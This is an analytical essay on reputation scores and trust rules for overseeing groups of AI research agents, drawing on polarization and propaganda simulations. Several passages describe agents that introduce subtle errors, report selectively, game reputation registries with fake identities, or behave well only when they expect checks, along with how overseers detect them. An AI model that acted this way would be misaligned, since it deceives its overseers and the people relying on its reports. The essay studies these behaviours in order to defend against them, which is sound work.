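Several experiments have tested whether scores protect a group of agents from members that try to mislead it. *An Adversary-Resistant Multi-Agent LLM System via Credibility Scoring* (Ebrahimi, Dehghankar and Asudeh, 2025) used teams of five agents, three of which were told to introduce subtle errors. After each question, a judge model estimated how much each agent had contributed to the team's answer. An agent's score then rose or fell according to its contribution and the quality of the answer.

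The scores usually helped. With the model Qwen2.5, a coordinator that saw the scores answered 75.5% of school mathematics problems correctly, compared with 65% for one that did not. But a simple majority vote did better on those problems. Ebrahimi and colleagues suggest that the judge sometimes gave misleading agents too much credit because it made mistakes about which agent had contributed what. Scores of this kind depend on how capable the judge is. When the researchers replaced the judge with a weaker model, Qwen2.5's accuracy fell by 54%.

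*MiniRep* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested a wider range of scores on groups of ten agents, up to three of them malicious. When no agents attacked, an equal vote was the best of the seven existing or simple methods on three of four measures. When some did, the Beta score was best on three of the four. Reputation therefore seems most useful when some agents are actively misleading the group.

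Zhang and colleagues' system, MiniRep, also assesses each new answer before counting it and limits the combined influence of agents built on the same model. On competition mathematics, it averaged 62.0% accuracy under attack, compared with 54.4% for the Beta score. Its results on the other tasks were mixed. Because they compared whole systems, the gain on mathematics might come from assessing the current answer rather than from the reputation score.

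In both experiments, a judge could assess the answers soon afterwards, and the bad agents were trying to produce wrong ones. But a selective agent's report may contain no errors, so a judge that reads only the answer would probably give it full marks. These results support weighting agents by their past reliability in general, but they don't show that a score can detect selective reporting.

### How reputation systems fail

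The easiest way for an operator to escape an agent's bad record is to rename the agent. Under the Beta(8, 2) prior, a new agent starts at .80, so an operator whose agent has fallen to .60 gains by renaming it. Friedman and Resnick (2001) analysed this problem for people on the internet in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*. Cooperation can survive if established members treat newcomers poorly until they have "paid their dues", but this also penalises honest newcomers. An overseer who controls registration can treat newcomers more gently by basing a new agent's prior on the record of its operator's other agents. Only operators with no history would then need a probation period in which their agents' reports carry little weight.

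People can also use false identities to inflate an agent's ratings. On ERC-8004, Xiong and colleagues found that a single top rating would raise the median agent's average above 90, at a median cost of about 0.25 to 5.5 cents, depending on the blockchain. Between 59% and 91% of reviewers shared a source of funds with other reviewers, which suggests coordination but doesn't prove it. Excluding their ratings would leave 87% of the rated agents on one blockchain with no ratings. The registry's specification warns against using unfiltered averages, but at least 98.7% of the ratings on each blockchain came with no evidence that the reviewer had dealt with the agent. An overseer can avoid this problem by accepting only results from checks it ran itself.

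Agents may also behave well only where they expect checks. The overseer can reduce this risk by choosing which reports to check at random after submission, when agents can no longer adjust their work. An agent might still build a good record and then change, so the overseer should also keep either a score based only on recent checks, as Zhang and colleagues do, or a CUSUM.

When agreement earns a good score, an agent can do well by copying the majority without analysing anything. *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors* guards against this by evaluating each agent's first answer, before it has seen anyone else's. Agents that share training data may still give the same answer without copying, so this protects only against deliberate or learned conformity.

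The opposite problem is that an agent whose score depends on agreement loses reputation when it is right and most others are wrong. Its lower score reduces its weight in the pooled answer, which then moves closer to the majority's view and makes the agent's next dissent look even worse. To avoid this, the overseer can leave everyone's score unchanged after a disagreement until fresh data show who was right. Disputed questions are also good candidates for extra checks, since a dissenting agent may have found an error that the others share.

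## How distrust of those who disagree polarizes a research community

An overseer who checks agents against fresh data can tell each agent how much to trust the others. Agents without such trust weights need their own rule, and the easiest is to trust those who already agree with them. In *Scientific Polarization*, O'Connor and Weatherall (2017) simulated communities that follow this rule. They found that the communities often polarize, meaning that they split permanently into subgroups with opposing beliefs about a matter of fact, even though every member runs sound tests and shares all its results.

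O'Connor and Weatherall's real-world example is chronic Lyme disease. Antibiotics usually cure Lyme, a tick-borne infection, but some patients stay ill after treatment. A minority of physicians think the infection persists and prescribe long courses of antibiotics. The majority blame damage the infection has already done or other illnesses, and point to trials in which long courses did not help. O'Connor and Weatherall think nearly everyone on both sides wants to help the patients, and both sides can read the same articles. But the majority regard the minority as quacks, and the minority suspect the majority of serving industry, so each side discounts the other's evidence.

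### The model without mistrust

Each agent in the model chooses between two actions, such as an old and a new treatment. The agents know that the old one succeeds half the time. The new one is slightly better, but they know only that it is either slightly better or slightly worse. Each agent starts with a random credence, a degree of belief between 0 and 1, that the new action is better.

In every round, the agents with credences above .5 try the new action a fixed number of times and tell everyone how often it succeeded. The others use the old action, which provides no new information because its success rate is already known. The economists Bala and Goyal developed this framework, and the philosopher Kevin Zollman adapted it to scientific communities.

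Suppose the new action succeeds 60% of the time if it is better and 40% if it is worse. Seven successes in ten trials are then (.6/.4)⁴, or about 5.1, times as likely if it is better than if it is worse. An agent that trusts the result multiplies its odds that the action is better by 5.1, so a credence of .6 rises to .88.

If everyone trusts everyone, the community always reaches a consensus, usually the right one. But sometimes an unlucky run of results pushes every agent's credence that the new action is better below .5. The agents then stop testing it and never discover their mistake.

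### Adding mistrust

A mistrustful agent is unsure whether the evidence in a report is real. O'Connor and Weatherall therefore replace ordinary Bayesian updating with Jeffrey's rule, which the philosopher Richard Jeffrey devised for uncertain evidence:

new credence = P(H|E) × q + P(H|not E) × (1 − q)

H is the hypothesis that the new action is better, E is the reported result, and q is the agent's credence that E really occurred. P(H|E) is the credence in H that the agent would have if it were certain of E. The value of q depends on how much the two agents disagree:

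q = 1 − min(1, d·m) × (1 − P(E))

Here d is the distance between their credences, m is the strength of mistrust, and P(E) is the probability the agent gave the result before hearing the report. An agent is at distance zero from itself, so it trusts its own results completely. When d·m reaches 1, q equals P(E), so the report changes neither the agent's credence in E nor its credence in H.

Substituting the second formula into the first shows that the agent moves a fraction 1 − d·m of the way from its present credence to the credence it would have under full trust. If d·m is 1 or more, its credence does not change.

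O'Connor and Weatherall give an example with two agents, whose credences are .6 and .3. The first tests the new action, gets seven successes in ten, and moves to .88. If the second fully trusted this evidence, it would move to .68. The table shows what happens at different levels of mistrust.

| Strength of mistrust (m) | Second agent's new credence | Distance from the first agent | Weight of the first agent's next report |
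|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | .68 | .20 | 100% |
| 1 | .57 | .31 | 69% |
| 2 | .45 | .43 | 14% |
| 3 | .34 | .55 | 0% |

If m is 0 or 1, the second agent ends up above .5 and starts testing the new action itself. If m is 2, which matches the figure of .45 in the original example, the second agent stays below .5 and does not test the new action. Both agents have moved towards the truth, but the first has moved further, so they trust each other less than before.

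This split is not yet permanent. If the first agent got seven successes again, the second would move to just above .50 and begin its own tests. But an agent that started at .2 would move only to .27 after the first report. It would then be .61 away from the first agent, too far to be influenced when m is 2, so it would ignore all further reports unless bad results brought the first agent back below .77.

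### What happened in the simulations

O'Connor and Weatherall ran 1,000 simulations for each combination of settings. They varied the size of the community from 2 to 20 agents, the new action's success rate from .501 to .8, the number of trials per round from 1 to 100, and m from 0 to 3. Every agent received every result, so unequal access to information did not cause their disagreements.

Across all the settings in which agents ignored those they distrusted, 50% of runs ended in polarization, 40% in a true consensus and 10% in a false one. O'Connor and Weatherall warn against taking these percentages too seriously, because they depend on which settings went into the average. They also count a run as polarized if even one agent permanently disagrees with the rest, so the 50% includes communities with a lone sceptic. Under this definition, larger communities polarized slightly more often,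 because they were more likely to include at least one agent who started out too sceptical to be persuaded.

Stronger mistrust led to more polarization and left more agents with the false belief. A higher success rate for the new action helped, because clear evidence raises credences quickly. But when mistrust was strong enough, almost all communities polarized even if the new action was obviously better.

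At m = 1, agents at opposite extremes still listened to each other a little, and every community eventually agreed. Agreement took two to three times as long on average as it did without mistrust, and in the meantime a community could look as divided as a permanently polarized one. An overseer who sees two camps should therefore check whether the sceptics' credences still move when new results arrive.

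The agents in these simulations all follow the same rule, draw their results from the same unbiased source and honestly report all their results. A lasting disagreement between two groups of AI agents is therefore not evidence that either group reports selectively, and tests for selective reporting could correctly clear every agent in both groups.

In the model, there is some reason to side with the group that is still testing the new action. If the action were worse, its supporters would keep trying it until their own results, which they trust completely, eventually persuaded them to stop, whereas sceptics who are wrong run no tests that could correct them. In *Comment on Endogenous Epistemic Factionalization*, a reader describes an informal simulation in which agents estimated the new action's success rate instead of just asking whether it was better. Their final estimates were at or below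 the true rate. This argument fails if the supporters select their results, and it is weaker in real research, where sceptics usually run studies too.

### Updating against distrusted evidence

In a second version of the model, an agent that strongly distrusts a colleague treats a report as evidence against what it says. O'Connor and Weatherall call this anti-updating. They remove the limit on d·m, so q can fall below P(E), though never below zero:

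q = max(1 − d·m × (1 − P(E)), 0)

The sceptic is again at .27, with m = 2, and a colleague at .88 reports another seven successes in ten. With full trust, the sceptic would move up to .65. In the first version, it ignores the report and stays at .27. With anti-updating, q drops to zero, so the sceptic becomes certain that the result did not occur and moves down to .23.

Each new success now pushes the sceptics further away, so one camp's confidence ends up above .99 and the other's below .01. Polarization was only slightly more common than in the first version, but more agents usually ended up wrong. Moderate colleagues could have persuaded some of these agents, but the most confident supporters drove those agents away first. In a few settings, mostly with small communities, anti-updating did slightly better on average.

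An AI agent might do something similar if its instructions describe certain sources as deceptive. Telling it to treat another agent's reports with caution would be safer than telling it that they are usually false, unless the overseer has good evidence that they are.

### When a split becomes permanent

O'Connor and Weatherall also tried curves in which trust falls off exponentially or in an S-shape. The results were similar as long as reports had no positive influence beyond some distance between beliefs, so the exact formula for trust matters less than whether such a cutoff exists. With the original formula, the cutoff is 1/m. At m = 2, an agent at .99 has no positive influence on agents at .49 or below. At m = 1.1, this is true only for agents below about .08.

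If every report keeps some influence, however small, the sceptics are eventually persuaded, but this can take too long to matter in practice. Suppose a sceptic whose credence is .2 gives every report 5% of its full weight, and each report shows six successes in ten. The sceptic would need about 32 reports to get above .5, compared with two under full trust. An overseer who sets a minimum weight to prevent polarization should therefore make it large enough to persuade sceptics before the project ends, though the minimum also protects the influence of a biased member.

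Another option is to require sceptics to run some tests of their own. This follows from the model, though O'Connor and Weatherall do not test it. If the sceptic with a credence of .27 tried the new action ten times and got seven successes, its credence would rise to .65, because it fully trusts its own results. Such tests are easy for agents that analyse existing data or run simulations, but harder if each test involves patients.

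O'Connor and Weatherall suggest asking a neutral group to review the evidence, since both sides might trust people with less extreme views. Under their formula, however, sceptics may trust the group much less once it updates on its own findings. Suppose a neutral reviewer at .6 reports seven successes in ten to the sceptic at .27, again with m = 2. The sceptic moves to .40, but the reviewer has seen the same result and moves to .88. The sceptic then gives the reviewer's next report only about 4% of its full weight. A neutral reviewer should probably publish all its evidence at once, before its own conclusion makes the sceptics distrust it.

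### Disagreement that spreads to other questions

Agents usually work on more than one question, and they may judge a colleague by all of its views. Weatherall and O'Connor's *Endogenous Epistemic Factionalization* (2018) extends the model to this case. Its agents test several propositions and mistrust evidence from agents whose beliefs differ from their own. The communities split into factions, and an agent's belief about one question predicts its beliefs about the others well.

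Suppose, for example, that m = 1 and trust depends on the straight-line distance between two agents' credences on two unrelated questions. The first agent has credences of .9 and .9. A second agent, at .9 and .1, is .8 away, so it gives the first agent's reports 20% of their full weight and may change its mind about the second question. A third agent, at .1 and .1, is 1.13 away and ignores the first agent's reports on both questions. If there had been only one question, the third agent would have been .8 away and would have given those reports 20% of their full weight.

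Agents that agree on one question therefore tend to come to agree on the other, while those that disagree on both stop learning from each other. Two agents' beliefs on two questions can also be up to √2 apart, so the level of mistrust at which total distrust becomes possible falls from m = 1 to m = 1/√2, or about .71.

An overseer could easily mistake these factions for the effect of a shared model, instruction or bias. If the agents that doubt an employment programme also doubt a new drug, their views may be correlated only because they read each other's reports. To check, the overseer could give the same questions to fresh copies that cannot see the other agents' work. A shared model or instruction should produce the same correlation in the copies, but factions of this kind cannot form among agents that have no contact.

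### The order of the evidence

In this model, two agents who start with the same beliefs and receive the same evidence may reach different conclusions if the evidence arrives in a different order, though the order should not matter. Suppose an agent and two colleagues all have credences of .6, and m is 2. One colleague reports seven successes in ten trials and the other reports three. The two results cancel out exactly, so with full trust the agent would end at .6.

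If the mistrustful agent reads the good result first, it moves to .88. It is now .28 away from the second colleague, so it gives the bad result only 43% of its full weight, ends at .76, and goes on testing the new action. If it reads the bad result first, it drops to .23, gives the good result 26% of its full weight, ends at .32, and stops testing the new action.

*Jeffrey conditioning, rigidity, and the defeasible red jelly bean* counts sensitivity to order among the problems that the philosopher Jonathan Weisberg has raised for Jeffrey's rule, and argues that it becomes more pressing once we recognise the role of background information. Part of the problem is easy to fix in O'Connor and Weatherall's model. If the agent decides how much to trust each colleague before reading any of that round's reports, it ends at .6 in both cases here. With partial trust, a small difference remains. For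 example, an agent at .5 whose colleagues are both at .8 would end at .48 or .52.

The order of results still matters from one round to the next, because early results move the agent's credence, which determines whom it trusts later. Any rule that bases trust on agreement will have this problem, so no small repair will fix it.

The objection is strong against the claim that the agents in the model are fully rational, but much weaker as evidence that real agents don't behave like those in the model. An overseer can test this directly for AI agents by giving several copies the same reports in different orders and comparing their conclusions.

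### Whether the agents are being reasonable

O'Connor and Weatherall claim that the rule is justifiable, but not that it is rational. An agent's own beliefs are its clearest guide to whether a colleague has been right before, so a colleague who disagrees looks less reliable. In lecture slides on the model, Weatherall (2025) calls this kind of trust reasonable and common in science.

In *Rational Polarization*, Dorst argues that standard Bayesian assumptions make predictable polarization irrational however people distribute their trust, and he cites this model among the attempts to show otherwise. His argument rests on the martingale property, which *Polarization is not standard Bayesian* also discusses. This property requires a Bayesian's credence today to equal the average of the credences it expects to have in future. An agent that could foresee becoming more sceptical should therefore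 be more sceptical already. Dorst thinks predictable polarization can be rational, so he rejects the standard assumptions.

In *Jeffrey conditionalization* (2020), Borut Trpin shows that some sequences of uncertain but non-misleading observations will foreseeably leave even a lone agent that follows Jeffrey's rule nearly certain of something false. The rule, as well as mistrust, might therefore contribute to the false beliefs in the simulations. The trials of other trust curves do not settle this, because they changed how trust declines with distance but kept Jeffrey's rule.

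### Other routes to the same split

Mistrust is only one way for honest agents to polarize. In *Conformity in Scientific Networks* (2018), Weatherall and O'Connor show that a wish to conform can also polarize them, but whether it does depends heavily on who is connected to whom. They say that mistrust polarizes communities regardless of the network. This seems plausible, since an agent can ignore a colleague in any network, but their simulations of mistrust all used communities in which everyone was connected.

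Agents can also split over what a result means. Michelini, Osorio and colleagues (2023), in *Scientific Disagreements and the Diagnosticity of Evidence*, simulated scientists whose background assumptions led them to give the same evidence different diagnostic value. This sometimes polarized the community, and polarization was more likely when the scientists shared more data. If agents disagree about what results show, an overseer who circulates more results to resolve a split could therefore make it worse.

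In *Free Information Disrupts Even Bayesian Crowds* (2026), agents update by Bayes' rule and willingly pass on evidence against their own views, but they are more likely to meet agents with similar beliefs. As the community polarizes, they meet those who disagree with them less often and hear more evidence for what they already think. Software that sends each agent the most relevant reports could have the same effect if it treats agreement as a sign of relevance.

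But greater influence between agents is not always better. In *Learning Whom to Trust*, Bontemps and Banerjee (2026) simulated agents that learn which of two options gives the higher reward and give more weight to colleagues who seem confident. Moderate influence helped the group correct its mistakes, but strong influence could lock the whole group into the wrong choice after a few confident early errors. Weak links between subgroups preserved disagreement. O'Connor and Weatherall likewise note that temporary disagreement can be useful because it keeps a community testing more than one theory.

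These simulations all use simple programmed rules, and AI research agents may behave differently. According to a survey of earlier work in *Agent-based Modeling* (2026), Chuang and colleagues found in 2024 that networks of language-model agents drifted towards consensus unless the researchers induced confirmation bias, a tendency to favour information that fits existing beliefs. Piao and colleagues found in 2025 that polarization emerged when thousands of such agents formed their own networks. Both experiments were about opinions, so they are only weak evidence of how research agents would treat each other's data. But they suggest that an overseer who finds a split should look first at the agents' instructions and at how the software decides whose reports each agent reads.

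## Which trust rules guard against a biased researcher without polarizing

Every agent in O'Connor and Weatherall's polarization model was honest, so mistrust could only do harm. When one agent is biased, the others do better if they discount its reports. To decide whom to discount, they need a rule that does not also make them dismiss everyone who disagrees with them.

### A biased agent among honest ones

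In *The problem of intransigently biased agents* (2015), Holman and Bruner studied a community with one biased member. The biased agent tests only the worse of two actions, and its results make that action look better than it is. They conclude that such an agent prevents the community from ever converging to the truth.

More data may not correct one agent's bias if the community simply averages all the agents' results. Suppose a treatment succeeds in 50% of patients, nine honest agents report that rate, and a biased agent reports 70%. If all ten contribute equally, the pooled rate settles at 52%, however many patients they treat. If a rival treatment succeeds in 51%, the community will keep preferring the worse treatment.

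In one of Holman and Bruner's solutions, the agents choose whom to trust. Each agent checks whether a colleague's data are plausible given its own current belief, and gives that colleague less weight if they are not. According to O'Connor and Weatherall, this significantly improves the scientists' beliefs.

The rule works better with large studies. If an agent believes that the treatment succeeds half the time, 7 successes in 10 patients will not surprise it (p = .34), but 70 in 100 will (p < .0001). In *How to Beat Science and Influence People*, Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner (2018) note that this is why scientists in Holman and Bruner's model do better with more data per study.

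However, the biased agent can mislead some of its colleagues. Suppose early reports have persuaded an agent that the success rate is 65%. A biased report of 70 successes in 100 looks ordinary to that agent (p ≈ .3), while an honest report of 50 in 100 looks implausible (p ≈ .002). The agent therefore gives less weight to its honest colleagues' reports and keeps trusting the biased agent's. O'Connor and Weatherall call this a type of polarization, because the misled agents and the others have little influence over each other.

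### Propagandists who share only real results

A source can also mislead without producing any biased data. The tobacco industry did this in 1954, when it sent nearly 200,000 doctors, journalists and policy makers a pamphlet that emphasised favourable research. Weatherall and colleagues modelled this strategy by adding policy makers and a propagandist to a community of honest scientists. The policy makers start out sceptical of the better action and run no tests, but they update on reports from some of the scientists. The propagandist sees every scientist's results and passes on only those that make the better action look worse.

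In many of the simulations, the scientists converged on the truth while the policy makers became nearly certain of the opposite. This happened even though nobody falsified anything and every scientist shared all its results with its neighbours.

The size of the studies largely determines whether this works. Suppose the new action succeeds 55% of the time and policy makers think the rate is either 55% or 45%. Each success then multiplies their odds in favor of 55% by 1.22, and each failure divides those odds by 1.22, so only the surplus of successes over failures matters. A study of ten trials has an average surplus of 1. About 26% of such studies have more failures than successes, with an average surplus of −3. The propagandist repeats all of these, which adds an average surplus of about −0.79 per scientist in the community. Policy makers who hear directly from fewer than 79% of the scientists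 will tend to drift towards the false belief that the rate is 45%.

The table applies the same arithmetic to larger studies, assuming that all the scientists test the new action.

| Trials per study | Studies that point the wrong way | Share of scientists a policy maker must consult |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 79% |
| 50 | 20% | 20% |
| 100 | 13% | 8% |

Adding scientists can mislead policy makers more if they still consult the same number. With ten-trial studies, a policy maker who consults five of six scientists gets an average surplus of 5 from them and −4.7 from the propagandist. With 20 scientists in the community, the propagandist's contribution becomes −15.8. Weatherall and colleagues found that larger communities often worsened policy makers' beliefs in this way, although community size also affects how quickly the scientists reach a consensus.

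The propagandist gets some of its power from repetition, because policy makers count a result twice if they hear it from both the scientist and the propagandist. If they count each result once, the share they must consult falls from 79% to 44%. Weatherall and colleagues also found that the propagandist was weaker without double counting.

They then gave the propagandist money for its own experiments, which it ran honestly but published selectively. Adding independent scientists always helped in this case, because they gave the propagandist nothing extra to share. The propagandist did best by running the smallest possible studies. If it reports ten trials as one study, it can publish an average of 0.79 more failures than successes, but if it reports each trial as a separate study, it can publish only the failures, which average 4.5.

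An AI agent that summarises other agents' work could mislead readers in the same way, even if every agent it reads is honest. To detect this, the overseer needs a log of both what the summarising agent read and what it passed on. If 26% of the reports it read were unfavourable and all five it passed on were unfavourable, the probability of this happening by random selection is about .001. Relevance may explain some of the difference, so the comparison should use reports on the same question.

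### Learning whom to consult from past success

Barrett, Skyrms and Mohseni (2017), in *Self-Assembling Networks*, simulated agents that base trust on results instead of beliefs. Each agent's chance of finding the truth when it investigates a problem itself is drawn at random between 0 and 1 and then stays fixed. An agent can also ask a colleague, who passes on the truth if they know it.

Each agent chooses by drawing a ball from an urn, which starts with one ball for investigating alone and one for each agent. If the choice leads to the truth, the agent returns the ball and adds another of the same kind, which makes that choice more likely in future. Otherwise it just returns the ball.

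After 200 problems of 100 rounds each, agents were finding the truth 76.0% of the time in groups of five and 78.6% in groups of 20. Alone, they would have averaged 50%. The least reliable quarter gained most, reaching 73% in groups of five and 78% in groups of 20, instead of 12.5% alone. The most reliable quarter lost a little by consulting others, scoring 86% and 82% instead of 87.5%. When agents sometimes misunderstood each other, the overall averages fell to about 64% and 65%.

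These agents find out at once whether they have learned the truth, and none of their colleagues is biased. Research agents usually lack both advantages. If they treated a significant result as a success, the same rule could lead them to biased colleagues. With the earlier base rate of 30%, an agent that reports the best of six outcomes gets a positive result 46% of the time, so its colleagues would learn to consult it more often than an honest agent.

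### Four rules for the same two colleagues

The rules are easiest to compare when one agent applies each of them to the same evidence. The agent here is the sceptic from the polarization model, whose credence that the new action is better is .27. The sceptic thinks the action succeeds either 60% or 40% of the time, and the true rate is 60%. An honest colleague with a credence of .88 reports 7 successes in 10. A biased colleague with a credence of .20 keeps reporting 3 in 10. The agreement rule uses the earlier formula with m = 2.

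| Rule | What determines the weight | Honest colleague who disagrees | Biased colleague who agrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement | Distance between the two agents' beliefs | None | 86% of full weight |
| Fit | How plausible the data look given the sceptic's own belief | Full weight | Full weight |
| Outlier | How far the colleague's data persistently differ from most other sources' data | Full weight | Little weight after about three reports |
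| Track record | Share of independent checks that the colleague's reports pass | Full weight | Little weight after ten or so checks |

The agreement rule misjudges both colleagues. The fit rule accepts the honest evidence, which would raise the sceptic's credence to .65, but it also accepts the biased evidence. At a credence of .27, the sceptic expects a success rate of about 45%, so neither 7 nor 3 successes in 10 is surprising. Even after three biased reports, 9 successes in 30 are only 1.7 standard errors below what it expected. If it has updated on each report, its expectation will also have fallen, so the reports will look even more plausible.

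The outlier rule does better here because most of the other sources are honest. Going by their results, we would expect 18 successes in 30, so the biased colleague's 9 is 3.4 standard errors too low. O'Connor and Weatherall suggest that this rule is harder to follow but less likely to polarize a community, though they do not simulate it. Their reasoning is plausible for their own model, because all its agents draw results from the same source, so an agent's data give the others no lasting reason to distrust it, whatever it believes.

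### Where the outlier rule fails

The outlier rule depends on most sources being sound. Suppose nine agents share a bias and report a success rate of 40%, while one honest agent reports 60%, each from 100 trials. The honest agent's result is about four standard errors from the others, so the rule discounts it, just as it would discount a lone biased agent if the figures were reversed. This is a realistic danger with language models because their errors are correlated, and adding more copies of the majority makes the honest agent look more unusual.

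A correct minority view can go unaccepted for decades, as happened with the theory that bacteria cause stomach ulcers. O'Connor and Weatherall (2019), in *False Beliefs and the Social Structure of Science*, describe a 1954 study that found no bacteria in the stomachs of more than 1,000 patients and helped turn researchers away from the theory. Robin Warren and Barry Marshall revived it about 30 years later, and Marshall tested it by drinking the bacteria, which inflamed his stomach lining, and then treating himself with antibiotics. A rule that discounts outliers would have counted against them from the start, whereas under a track-record rule their credibility would have depended on the results of such tests.

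The outlier rule can also preserve a split if each camp compares new reports only with those of its own members. Suppose one camp counts any job as employment and the other counts only jobs that last six months. Their honest estimates of a programme's effect are 8 points and 2 points, with a standard error of 2.2. Each camp finds the other's reports consistently 2.7 standard errors from its own and ignores them. The outlier rule then works like the agreement rule, because each camp chose its comparison group by who agreed with it. Comparing reports with those of the whole community would favour the larger camp, so it is better to compare only reports that measure the same outcome in the same way.

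A track record can also mislead because the checks may measure the wrong thing. In the 1980s, doctors prescribed drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, hoping to prevent deaths from heart attacks. O'Connor and Weatherall explain that drug companies had funded only researchers who measured whether the drugs made heartbeats regular. They did, so the studies would probably have passed any replication check that used the same measure. A large trial later found that the drugs increased deaths, and one estimate attributes more than 100,000 deaths to them.

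Holman and Bruner call this kind of funding industrial selection. The funder gives more money to researchers whose methods already produce the results it wants, so nobody has to change a researcher's methods or hide a result. An overseer could do the same by accident. If agents with more positive findings get more computing time, their reports will come to make up most of the evidence, and the outlier rule will then count against the other agents.

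### Which scores depend on the conclusion

The same distinction applies to an AI agent's reputation score. An overseer can test any score by asking whether it would change if the agent had reached the opposite conclusion from equally good data. On simulated tasks, the overseer can check this directly by swapping the treatment and control labels. An honest agent's estimate then changes sign, but its score should stay the same.

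Ratings from peers with strong opinions and scores based on agreement with the majority will often fail this test. Dawid and Skene's method has the same weakness unless the overseer sets some answers in advance. A judge model that marks reports for plausibility in effect applies the fit rule, so it may give a surprising but correct result a low mark. Hiding the direction of the result from the judge would help, although the rest of the report may reveal it.

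The replication check guards against a biased researcher without polarizing, because it uses only the size of the gap between the reported and fresh estimates. A report of +5 points that comes out at +4 on fresh data scores the same as a report of −5 that comes out at −4. The selection multiplier also meets this standard if it defines a favourable result by its two-sided p-value. It then measures only whether a lower p-value makes the agent more likely to choose an analysis, whichever direction the effect runs.

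The rate of positive results is a harder case because it depends on how often the agent finds an effect, even though it may not depend on the effect's sign. This is another reason to use the rate only to decide which agents to check. Results on known-null tasks also depend on whether the agent finds an effect, but the overseer has set the true answer for those tasks and doesn't have to rely on anyone's opinion.

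### Evidence from AI research agents

Recent work on AI research communities uses some of these ideas but does not test the four rules against each other. *A Society of Researchers* (Asaria, Gandhi and Salomone, 2026) describes a running system in which about ten thousand AI researchers compete for computing time. Some are sceptics that propose replications and stress tests. They never exchange messages with the researchers they check, and the system records the sceptics' negative results as contributions.

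Several groups in this system tested the same claim about training language models without exchanging messages, and they did not all reach the same answer. The human in charge then funded work to settle the question, as someone following the track-record rule would do. But Asaria and colleagues have not yet compared their system with other ways of organising agents, and their papers have had no external review. They also leave open whether a well-executed negative result should count as a success in an agent's reputation. The argument above implies that it should, because otherwise an agent's score would depend on its conclusions.

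Their experience also shows that banning messages does not guarantee independence. One agent found another group's experiment on the shared computing system, mistook it for its own earlier work and cited the results. An overseer who counted those results as a second confirmation would be counting the same evidence twice.

*Navigating Epistemic Monocultures in AI-Driven Science* (2026) simulates researchers that sometimes copy the research strategy of their most successful neighbour if that would improve their own results. As in the model by Barrett and colleagues, agents can see who has succeeded, so the simulation does not show how they should treat a colleague who only appears successful.

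The case for the track-record rule over the others therefore rests mainly on arithmetic and on simulations of much simpler agents. An overseer could test it by sending four groups of identical AI agents the same reports, some from a biased source, and instructing each group to use a different rule. The overseer could then measure how far each group ends up from the truth and whether its members still respond to new evidence.

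### Safeguards and what they cost

**A minimum weight** keeps a split from becoming permanent, but it also lets biased reports continue to affect the pooled estimate. Suppose nine honest agents and one selective agent evaluate the useless employment programme, and the selective agent's estimates are 5 points too high. If the others give it a minimum weight of 10% of an honest agent's, the pooled estimate is only about 0.05 points too high. If its operator registers 50 copies and each gets the minimum, the error rises to 1.8 points. Each operator's agents should therefore share one minimum, although this gives less weight to an operator with several independent agents.

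**Scores that ignore direction.** A replication check that treats overestimates and underestimates alike cannot favour one side of a dispute, but it is less sensitive to a bias whose direction the overseer already suspects. The selective agent in this example fails about 63% of such checks. It would fail about 78% if the overseer counted only overestimates and set the threshold so that honest agents still passed 80% of the time. Overseers can record the direction of errors separately and use it to correct pooled estimates, without letting it affect how often they check the agent.

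An overseer that chooses which reports to check may look hardest at those it disagrees with, and the failures it finds will seem to confirm its suspicion. **Choosing reports at random** prevents this, but most of the checks will fall on reports that nobody disputes. If 5% of an agent's reports concern disputed questions, ten random checks have a 60% chance of missing all of them, so the overseer will still need separate checks to settle the disputes.

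**A neutral pooled analysis.** A neutral reviewer should include every registered result and count each one once. Giving the two sides equal space is not neutral, as Weatherall and colleagues show by simulating a journalist who shares one result for each side in every round. Compared with sharing two results at random, this never improved policy makers' beliefs and often slowed their progress towards the truth. If each study has ten trials of an action that succeeds 55% of the time, a balanced pair of studies has on average about 0.5 more successes than failures, compared with 2 more for a random pair.

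Pooling results cannot remove a bias that most of them share, and it can spread a mistake quickly. O'Connor and Weatherall describe the Zollman effect, in which well-connected communities reach consensus sooner but are more likely to settle on a false one, because a run of misleading results can persuade everyone at once. The effect appears only under some conditions. An overseer can reduce the risk by letting agents finish their own tests before they see the pooled results, much as Asaria and colleagues let their researchers compare findings only at intervals. The drawback is that some agents will waste computing time on ideas that others have already ruled out.
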